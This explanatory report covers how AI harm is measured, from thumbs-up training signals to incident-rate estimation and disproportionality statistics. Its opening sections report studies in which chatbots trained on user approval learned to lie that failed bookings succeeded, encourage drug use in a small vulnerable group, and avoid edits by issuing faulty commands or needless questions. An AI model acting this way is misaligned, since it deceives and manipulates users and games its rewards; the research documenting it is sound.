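In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

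The share of thumbs-up ratings was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the conversation. In a separate sample that included both rated and unrated conversations, the researchers found people who had come to believe in conspiracies against them, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most expressed no regret. By contrast, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had acted on Claude's suggestions in ways that conflicted with their own values. Many of these users said in the conversation that they regretted it, for instance after sending a message Claude had drafted. Developers can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find some harm, but mainly harm that users have already recognised.

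The comparison does not show that a misleading answer gets more approval than the same person would have given an honest one. People who confide in a chatbot may give a thumbs-up to almost anything. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain it, but they could not compare two answers given to the same user.

They also found that Claude made many judgements about people who were not in the conversation. When users asked for moral verdicts, they most often asked about someone in their own lives, such as a partner. Claude sometimes called these people "toxic" or "narcissistic", and some users decided to end relationships based on its verdicts. People harmed by being judged unfairly had no part in rating the verdict.

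A reward model trained on more than user satisfaction did not correct the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited answers encouraging users to hand over their judgement. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among up to 32 answers to each prompt. The chosen answers were about as likely to encourage users to hand over their judgement as answers picked at random, so the model neither favoured such answers, as users apparently did, nor discouraged them.

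Asking users again after a few weeks would catch some delayed harm, and OpenAI has made a related promise to weight long-term satisfaction. But Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the product, are much harder to predict from individual answers. Later ratings would also miss most harm to other people, because they would still come from the user.

### Learning which users reward bad advice

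Before either company published these results, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what repeated training on such approval could do. The researchers used language models to play the users and applied KTO several times to an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, each time with ratings of its latest answers. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed without the simulated user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

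In another setting, users described personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of them rated answers that encouraged the harmful behaviour as good. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sound advice. It could tell the two groups apart by how users described themselves, and KTO trained it towards the answers that the majority in each group rated as good.

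Adding safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking test, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users, presumably because the test prompts did not resemble those users' messages.

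The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some were unrealistic. The vulnerable users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the researchers report that the hints were not necessary for the result. A real assistant may have less information about what a user wants to hear.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when that information is hidden. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were to blame in a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

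Each time the researchers raised the share of validation-seeking users by 10 percentage points, the share of at-fault posters whom the model told they were in the right rose by 3 to 4 points. The model also sided with more of the blameless posters, and it distinguished the two groups at least as well as before. Training had lowered the model's threshold for siding with a poster. For example, the original model sided with 34% of at-fault posters and 61% of blameless ones. If a lower threshold raised the first figure to 50% and the model distinguished the groups equally well, the second would rise to about 75%.

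Asking for honesty hardly reduced the increase, which was 11 percentage points when at-fault posters asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 when they made no request. When users stated their wishes during training, the model went back to targeting. It sided at least 96% of the time with posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault.

The two studies suggest that the effect of a small group of users depends on whether the model can identify them. If it cannot, and Zhang and colleagues' trend holds for small shares, a 2% share of validation-seeking users would raise the rate of wrongful reassurance by less than one percentage point across all users. If the model can identify that 2%, nearly all of the harm falls on them. Memory features could make such users easier to identify, and OpenAI has said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

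Zhang and colleagues do not offer a reliable fix. Penalising the model for taking a poster's side gave different results from one training run to the next. They recommend that developers publish the mix of users they train on and add users who reward being challenged. Their users were also simulated, so the size of the effect with real users is unknown.

### The case for users' reactions

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, which may not reflect what a chatbot's users want. For example, an applicant knows whether a cover letter sounds like her, while an annotator can judge only whether it is well written. Users' reactions also cover requests that no researcher would think to include in a test.

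The GPT-4o episode partly supports this argument. OpenAI's own tests missed the problem, but the company recognised it within three days of starting the release by monitoring usage and user feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI also says the thumbs signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Complaints were a valuable warning to staff, who could read them and decide what they meant, even though using thumbs clicks as a training reward had probably made the model worse.

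Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses. This is an advantage of using annotators, though the chatbot can still learn to exploit mistakes that most of them make.

Companies still use signals from live users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model. Its developers judged them partly by user engagement in live tests. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training assistants, alongside artificial data that developers generate from written principles. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it said that feedback on the model had shaped the controls for warmth and enthusiasm in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Particle News. Such controls let users choose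 a tone, so OpenAI doesn't have to find a single tone that gets the most clicks.

Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding assistant on what users do with its answers as well as how they reply. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they release versions of the assistant, observe how users respond, and turn the responses into rewards. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. After this training, users kept 2.28% more of the assistant's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

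Whether a programmer keeps an edit is better evidence of its quality than a heart reaction, but Cursor's assistant also learned to avoid bad labels. It issued faulty tool commands and asked unnecessary questions instead of editing the code. Presumably these responses scored better than a bad edit because they left no edit for the user to reject. Meta had counted silence as a bad label, which produced a chatbot that sought approval, while Cursor's rewards made it safer for the assistant not to edit. A developer who trains on reactions has to assign some value to responses that get none, and the model will learn to exploit that value if it is wrong.

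## Estimating how often harm occurs

A count of incidents can rise because a system has become more harmful, because more people use it, or because people report more of the harm it does. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI models, cites 149 recorded AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It takes the rise as a sign that companies deploy AI faster than anyone can check it. But if people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, recorded incidents per use roughly halved.

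To turn a count into a rate, we have to divide it by exposure and allow for unreported harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha and colleagues) proposes a way to do this with public data, by comparing two periods to see whether harm grew faster or slower than exposure.

### From a question to a trend

The method starts with a question that has four parts: a subject at risk, an opportunity for harm, a timeframe, and a risk event to count. For the woman with the heart condition, the question might be, "Of the people taking a heart medicine (subject) who ask a chatbot whether they can stop (opportunity) in one year (timeframe), how many does it tell to stop without seeing a doctor (risk event)?" If the risk event were falling ill, the count from the same conversations would be much smaller.

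The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source |
| 2 | An estimate that combines several partial sources |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains |

An analyst abstains when experts can't agree, or when their range runs over more than two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100. Otherwise the two trends place the question in one of four categories:

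| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Self-driving cars are an example of the method applied to fairly good data. American companies must report certain crashes to the government, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving property damage rather than injuries. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, so the trend is mitigating even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The mileage figures are less reliable than the crash counts, because the industry's totals don't match calendar years and the 2025 figure is extrapolated from milestones announced by one company, Waymo.

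Other systems have no standard unit of use comparable to miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates exposure to deepfakes from the number of stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, have given to open-source deepfake tools. Stars measure interest in a tool, so the estimated trend is right only if use per star stays about the same.

Mengesha and colleagues abstain from estimating how often facial recognition causes wrongful arrests. They found only a few documented cases a year, and the best figure for police use, about 60,000 searches over several years, covered only federal agencies, although state and local police do most of the searching. They argue that abstaining is useful because it identifies the data someone would need to collect.

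### The self-harm case

Their main example is the number of conversations per year in which an American user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and gets a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. They compare 2024 with 2025.

Incident databases give a first impression of how often harm occurs. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matches in 2024 and 12 in 2025. In the OECD's monitor, it found eight in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Many of the OECD matches were duplicates or general articles about the problem. Removing these left one case in 2024 and three in 2025, which the researchers counted as one harm and four harms respectively.

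The matches from the AI Incident Database also needed cleaning. Both matches from 2024 were individual suicides, but only six of the 12 from 2025 were individual cases. Three others were reports of safety tests, and three were broader accounts. The language model's estimate for the 12 entries was between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all from two of the broader accounts. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That figure counts people who might receive a harmful response, so it can't serve as a minimum for harm.

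The researchers then made their own estimate in four steps:

1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the missing months.
2. They assumed that 18% of the users were American, and scaled the result up to include other chatbots in proportion to web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
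3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which gave the exposure.
4. They multiplied the exposure by the share of responses that fall short, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
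| Harmful conversations per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

(The paper prints the last division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.) Harm rose, but exposure rose faster, so the trend is mitigating.

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A program drew random values for the four quantities within roughly those ranges, classified each draw, and reduced the weight of all four categories when the draws disagreed about a trend's direction. This gave 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. Without the reduction, the same assumptions would give about 82%, 4% and 14%. The 31.6% therefore comes mostly from the reduction and is not the probability that harm per exposure stayed flat.

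The program also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure share. If they overestimated the number of users in 2025, they overestimated harm by the same proportion, and the error cancels when harm is divided by exposure. If the factor of two for harm already includes the uncertainty in exposure, letting that part cancel would raise the weight on mitigating to about 80%. The classification would then depend almost entirely on the failure shares.

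### Where the failure shares come from

The 0.15% and the failure shares come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The earlier version complied with its guidelines 77% of the time and the later one 91%. Mengesha and colleagues rounded the failure shares to 20% and 8%.

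OpenAI chose these test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If ordinary conversations go wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 falls to 400,000. A response can also break OpenAI's guidelines without encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The 2.4 million and 4 million figures therefore do not measure how many harmful conversations took place.

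The trend has somewhat better support. OpenAI estimates that the rate of responses violating its self-harm guidelines fell by 65% as it introduced the new model and other safeguards, close to the drop of about 61% between the two test results. The timing also fits, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October. But comparing 2024 with 2025 also requires a failure share for GPT-4o, the main earlier model, and the evidence for the 60% figure is weak. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI presented some results only as graphs or relative changes and published nothing on models before GPT-4o.

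One of those relative changes suggests a much lower figure for GPT-4o. In a separate test, clinicians found that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. If the same reduction applied to the automated test, GPT-5's failure share of 9% would imply about 19% for GPT-4o. Harm per exposure would then have fallen by only about a fifth between 2024 and 2025, and the program would put about 70% of the weight on "unclassifiable". The two tests used different conversations and graders, so the 19% estimate is no more reliable than the 60% one. But both are defensible readings of the same source, and they lead to different classifications.

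Applying OpenAI's figures to every chatbot is also a problem. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, and Google, whose Gemini was the second largest chatbot, had published no comparable figure by May 2026. In 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 AI model variants. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other models of its generation. These results support the idea that newer models are safer, but they also show that one company's failure share is a poor estimate of another's.

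Comparing whole years hides changes between months. The paper's inputs imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, around 145,000 in July 2025, just before the first new model, and about 29,000 in December 2025. The first and last figures are similar because the number of users grew sevenfold while the failure share fell from 60% to 8%. The yearly totals show harm increasing, although the estimated weekly figure had returned to about its starting level by the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a period.

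### When reporting changes

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels because stable biases cancel, just as the reporting rate cancels when two versions of a system share it. But the reporting rate may change from one year to the next, and a doubled reporting rate looks exactly like doubled harm:

| | First year | Second year, if harm doubles | Second year, if reporting doubles |
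|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting rate | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Reports | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Reporting rates can easily double when a harm gets into the news. In 2023, few people would have thought to search a relative's chat history after a suicide. The first lawsuits over chatbots and suicide gave families a reason to look and journalists a reason to write about what they found. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes parents who learned months after their daughter's suicide that she had confided in ChatGPT, because a friend asked to see her laptop.

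The self-harm case suggests that reporting changed. Matches in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while the researchers' estimate of harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7. If that estimate is right, a harmful conversation was 3.6 times as likely to produce a match in 2025 as in 2024. Counting only individual cases, which rose from two to six, reduces this factor to 1.8, and numbers this small could differ that much by chance. The researchers consider the database counts consistent with their estimate because both rose, but per relevant conversation, the individual cases stayed level while the estimate fell by 44%.

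The organisations that supply the data can also change. Mengesha and colleagues also cite annual figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which recorded 117 data breaches at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. They attribute the fall among large firms to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data, and they decline to classify the trend.

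Thumbs ratings have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations Claude's users rated, the share that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. They warn that the mix of people giving ratings may have changed over that period, so the rise does not establish that Claude's conversations became more harmful overall.

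A test can also favour newer models. If a company selects conversations because its current model handled them badly, the next model will probably do better on them even if it is no safer overall, because some of the original failures happened by chance. Comparing the two models doesn't remove this bias, since it affects the old model more than the new one.

Incidents often reach a database weeks or months after they happen, so the most recent months look safer than they were. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates the usual delay and scales up recent counts to correct for it. If 40% of incidents normally arrive within three months, a recent quarter with 20 entries so far probably had about 50 incidents. This correction assumes that delays aren't changing, but a burst of press interest could shorten them.

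### Comparing two databases

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both have missed. Ecologists use this idea, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one database has 80 incidents of some kind, another has 50, and 20 appear in both. The second database contains 20 of the first one's 80 incidents, or 25%. If it also contains 25% of all incidents, its 50 entries imply a total of 200. In general, for lists of size $n_1$ and $n_2$ with $m$ incidents in common, the estimate is

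$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{80 \times 50}{20} = 200.$$

The two databases hold 110 different incidents between them, so 90 would be missing from both. With only 20 shared incidents, chance alone gives a 95% interval for the total of about 140 to 250.

A worse problem is that the calculation assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely mainly on news reports. Suppose 800 incidents occurred and newspapers covered 200 of them. If each database independently picked up some of those 200, we could again see 80 incidents in one, 50 in the other and 20 in both. The estimate would again be 200, which is about right for incidents that made the news but misses the other 600. Two databases that draw on the same news will therefore usually give a total that is too low.

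Matching errors can push the estimate either way. If an analyst fails to recognise five of the 20 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises to 267. If she wrongly matches five pairs of different incidents, it falls to 160. The OECD's monitor makes matching harder because it groups articles within a four-day window, so Mengesha and colleagues expect it to split some incidents into several entries. The analyst must also exclude any incident that only one database would accept, such as a near miss.

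The databases can differ greatly in size even on one topic. Jiao and colleagues drew 1,143 of their child-related incidents from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These add up to their total of 1,331, so each incident is listed under only one database. To use capture–recapture, a researcher would have to find out which incidents were in two or more. With a third list, the researcher can check whether pairs of lists overlap more than they would by chance, but not whether all three miss the same little-noticed harms.

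The method works much better when one of the lists is a random sample, because the sample then doesn't favour conversations that users were likely to report. Suppose a company reads randomly chosen conversations until it has found 200 harmful ones, then checks its complaints and finds that users had reported four of them. The reporting rate is about 2%. If the company has 1,000 genuine reports in total, there were about 50,000 harmful conversations. With only four matches, though, the reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, which puts the total between about 20,000 and 200,000.

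### Sampling the logs directly

A company with access to its logs can measure the harm rate on a random sample of conversations instead of relying on reports. Sharma and colleagues did this at Anthropic with 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used one language model to filter out clearly irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest. They classified 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. With a sample this large, chance could move the rate by only about 0.004 percentage points either way.

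Errors by the models could matter far more. The filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the true rate may be a little higher. But if the rating model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings on a four-level scale. This is reassuring about the ratings in general, but it doesn't show how often the model rates a moderate case as severe, and the correction for labelling errors described earlier requires that kind of error rate.

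The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action that conflicted with their own values. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because a user who later regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

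The rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If programmers moved to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise without any change in its behaviour. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) documents a shift in what people use ChatGPT for, with practical advice now the largest category of requests, at 28.1%. A company should therefore report rates by topic as well as overall.

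OpenAI's 0.15% also comes from real use, but it is a share of weekly users, whereas Anthropic's figures are shares of conversations. A person who uses ChatGPT 50 times in a week has more chances to be counted than someone who uses it once. OpenAI's figure for messages is 0.05%, which includes implicit as well as explicit signs. More importantly, the 0.15% describes what users said, so it measures exposure, and the chatbot may have responded well to nearly all of them.

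OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably, because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI has to accept some false positives from its detection system to find most of the real cases, and it published no error rates for the system alongside the 0.15%. Even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

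Journalists and researchers have nevertheless applied the figure to periods well outside October 2025. NPR multiplied it by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion, which would raise the result to more than 1.5 million without a new measurement of the rate. Mengesha and colleagues applied the figure to every month back to January 2024. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time, so the share of users who mention suicide in a given week may well have changed.

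The newer figures mostly come from tests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's recent models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, but the conversations were simulated. OpenAI's new test, MentalHealthBench, has 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies. Its developers warn that the mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Transluce, which is independent of the companies, used anonymised data on real conversations to make its simulated users realistic, but it designed many of them as difficult edge cases, so its percentages also describe test performance.

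To estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly to people at risk, OpenAI would need to have clinicians judge the responses in a random sample of the real conversations that its system flags. Multiplying the share judged harmful by the number of flagged conversations would give an estimate of the number of harmful responses among them. OpenAI would also need to sample the conversations that the system did not flag.

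### When a sample contains no harm

Reading a sample of unflagged conversations will often turn up nothing. This doesn't mean that the harm rate is zero, but it does set a limit. If a share $h$ of conversations is harmful, the chance that $n$ random ones are all harmless is $(1-h)^n$. The largest harm rate that would still produce such a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-h)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

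If 1,000 random conversations contain no harm, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 0.3% (the rule of three). To show that it is below one in a million, a company would have to check about three million random conversations and find no harm.

Suppose a company has ten million conversations and its detection system flags 10,000. Staff read 500 of the flagged ones and find that 60% are harmful, which implies 6,000 harmful conversations. They also read 5,000 of the unflagged ones and find none. The rule of three puts the harm rate among unflagged conversations below 0.06%, but that still allows for about 6,000 harmful conversations among the 9.99 million unflagged ones. The company can't rule out that its system misses half of the harm, even though its staff read ten times as many unflagged conversations as flagged ones.

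The rule assumes that whoever checks the sample would recognise the harm. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation among 1.5 million in which a user had actually made a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values, so the rule gives an upper limit of two per million. But if the language models that checked the conversations would detect only one such case in ten, the limit rises to 20 per million, and it still doesn't cover cases that leave no trace in the transcript. The limit also rises if many of the conversations came from the same few users, because the sample then contains less independent information than its size suggests.

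An absence of harm reports is much weaker evidence of safety than a random sample in which reviewers found no harm. If a million conversations produce no reports, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three per million on the rate of reported harm. If users report 1% of harmful conversations, the harm rate could be as high as 300 per million. A company that doesn't know its reporting rate can't use the lack of reports to set any limit on the harm rate.

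## Finding groups and systems with unusually many reports

A regulator may be able to tell whether a chatbot does more harm than other chatbots, or harms some users more than others, even if it can't estimate how often the chatbot does harm. Drug regulators, who have a similar problem, compare reports of suspected side effects with one another because they often don't know how many patients took the medicine without trouble.

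### Comparing the mix of complaints

Suppose a public agency collects complaints about many chatbots and sorts them by topic:

| | Self-harm | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Other systems | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

Among the other systems, 2% of complaints concern self-harm. If A drew the same mix, about eight of its 400 complaints would, but the agency has received 40. The reporting odds ratio compares the two rows:

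$$\text{ROR} = \frac{40/360}{60/2940} = 5.4.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that self-harm is no more prominent among complaints about A than among complaints about the others. To allow for chance, the agency can calculate a 95% interval for the logarithm of the ratio,

$$\ln 5.44 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{360} + \frac{1}{60} + \frac{1}{2940}} = 1.69 \pm 0.41,$$

which gives a range of 3.6 to 8.2 for the ratio itself. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

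The agency doesn't need to know how many people use each system. If A had twice as many users, it would draw about twice as many complaints of both kinds, and the ratio would stay the same. It would also stay the same if A's users were twice as ready to complain about everything. The other complaints take the place of a count of exposures, but they do so properly only if A gives its users as much cause for other complaints as its rivals do. When that changes, the ratio moves even if nothing has happened to self-harm:

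| | A's self-harm complaints | A's other complaints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 360 | 5.4 |
| After A's owner fixes a billing fault | 40 | 120 | 16.3 |
| After a long outage annoys A's users | 40 | 1,960 | 1.0 |

A company could make its chatbot look three times as bad by fixing its billing system. It could also make the signal disappear by annoying its customers.

The ratio depends on the second row of the original table as much as on the first. If every chatbot encouraged self-harm as often as A does, and all drew the same other complaints, each would have a ratio of about 1 and the problem would be hidden. Drug-safety researchers call this masking. The agency could reduce it by comparing chatbots with a wider range of software, although people presumably complain about spreadsheet software for quite different reasons.

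### How drug regulators use the ratio

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) treats a high ratio as a reason to consider looking more closely at the individual reports. Regulators often base the alarm on the lower end of the interval instead of the ratio, so that a few reports can't easily trigger it. If the agency in the example had only two self-harm complaints out of 20 about A, and three out of 150 about the others, the ratio would still be 5.4, but the interval would run from 0.9 to 35, which wouldn't trigger the alarm.

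Some alarms will still be false. An agency that tracks 50 topics for 20 chatbots calculates 1,000 ratios. If no chatbot differed from the rest, about 25 of the intervals would lie entirely above 1 by chance, and repeating the calculation every month would produce more false alarms.

The guideline also recommends a short list of events that are known to be caused by medicines in most cases. Assessors see reports of these events whatever the statistics show. It suggests highlighting reports of deaths too, but warns that prioritizing all of them may produce many false signals. An agency for AI could likewise read every report of a suicide when it arrives. In large databases, calculating ratios separately by age or region has worked better than pooling all the reports. An AI agency might try calculating them separately by language, if each language had enough complaints.

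In *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) give stricter advice to researchers who publish these ratios. A ratio alone can't prove that a drug caused an event, show how often the event occurs or rank two drugs by risk. A ratio near 1 doesn't show that a drug is safe, nor does one below 1 show that it protects people. They note that almost three-quarters of published studies distort their findings, for instance by implying a cause without considering biases that could explain the result.

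By this standard, the agency can't say that A is 5.4 times as dangerous as its rivals. The European Medicines Agency cites research in which higher ratios tended to go with higher risks in independent studies, but Fusaroli and colleagues see little evidence that the ratio approximates the size of a risk. The two positions are compatible, because a ratio can tend to rise with risk without measuring its size. A ratio of 5.4 is still a good reason to read the 40 complaints and check the transcripts.

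### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

The reporting odds ratio has to use other complaints as a baseline because the agency doesn't know who uses each system. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, the administrator of a reporting scheme for one system knows each group's share of users and uses that as the baseline. If people over 65 make up 16% of users and file 28% of reports, their share of reports is 1.75 times their share of users.

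Let $u$ be the group's share of users and $m$ its share of reports. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{m}{u} = \frac{P(R=1 \mid G)}{P(R=1)},$$

where $G$ stands for membership of the group. Over-representation by 1.75 therefore means that members file reports 1.75 times as often as the average user. They may suffer more harm, or they may file more reports for each harmful event. To separate the two, let $\rho = P(R=1)/P(Y=1)$ be the number of reports per harmful event among all users, and $\rho_G$ the same figure within the group. Then

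$$\frac{m}{u} = \frac{\rho_G\, P(Y=1 \mid G)}{\rho\, P(Y=1)} = \frac{\rho_G}{\rho} \times \text{relative risk},$$

where the relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the overall one. If the group is over-represented by at least $\beta$, and files at most $b$ times as many reports per harmful event as users in general, then

$$\text{relative risk} \geq \frac{\beta}{b}.$$

With $\beta = 1.75$ and $b = 1.25$, the relative risk is at least 1.4. The administrator can conclude that older users suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user without knowing either group's actual rate of harm.

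The conclusion depends on the value of $b$, which can't be estimated from the reports. If $b$ could be as high as 1.75, the bound falls to 1 and gives no evidence of greater harm. That could easily happen, since Liu and colleagues found that Manhattan residents reported some street tree problems at about three times the rate of Queens residents. If two equally large groups suffered equal harm but one was three times as likely to report it, that group would be over-represented by a factor of 1.5.

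### From over-representation to a harm rate

With stronger assumptions, the researchers also derive a minimum for the group's actual harm rate, $h_G$. Let $T$ be how often harmed members of the group file reports, divided by the average rate of reports among all users, and let $F$ be the same ratio for unharmed members. The group's reports come from these two sources, so

$$\frac{m}{u} = T h_G + F(1 - h_G), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad h_G \geq \frac{\beta - F}{T - F},$$

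provided that $T$ is larger than $F$. In the researchers' example, $\beta$ is 1.5, $T$ is 2 and $F$ is 1, which gives a harm rate of at least 0.5. Half the group would have suffered harm.

A $T$ of 2 is far too low for a rare harm, although they call these assumptions generous. It means harmed people are only twice as likely to report as the average user, who probably has nothing to report. Suppose instead that users file one report per 10,000 conversations and report 5% of harmful ones. Then $T$ is 500, and with the same $\beta$ and $F$ the harm rate is at least $0.5/499$, or 0.1%. Anyone who uses the formula needs a good estimate of $T$, which requires knowing the reporting rate.

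The paper also gives a minimum for the gap between the flagged group and some other group. If there are no false reports and everyone reports harm equally readily, it puts the gap in harm rates at $\beta - 1$ or more. For $\beta = 1.5$ that would be 50 percentage points, which can't be right for a harm that affects 1% of users. Under these assumptions, $m/u$ is simply the group's harm rate divided by the overall harm rate, so

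$$h_G \geq \beta\, P(Y=1).$$

The overall rate is an average, so people outside the group must on average have a harm rate no higher than $P(Y=1)$. The gap is therefore at least

$$(\beta - 1)\, P(Y=1).$$

If the overall harm rate is 1%, the minimum gap is half a percentage point. The paper's general formula for the gap, $(\beta-1)/(T-F)$, gives the same answer, because $T$ must equal $1/P(Y=1)$ when there are no false reports and reporting rates are equal. The mistake is setting $T - F$ to 1. Without an outside estimate of $P(Y=1)$, the administrator learns only that the group's harm rate is at least $\beta$ times the average.

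### Betting against the null hypothesis

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator will want to look at them as they come in. An ordinary significance test is unreliable when repeated this way. Someone who runs a test with a 5% error rate after every report, and stops at the first positive result, will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

The researchers' preferred test works like a series of bets. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is that the group's share of reports is no more than $\beta$ times its share of users. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary dollar and bets before each report that it will come from the group. If $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, the report multiplies the money by

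$$1 + \lambda(1 - \beta u) \ \text{ if it comes from the group, and } \ 1 - \lambda \beta u \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

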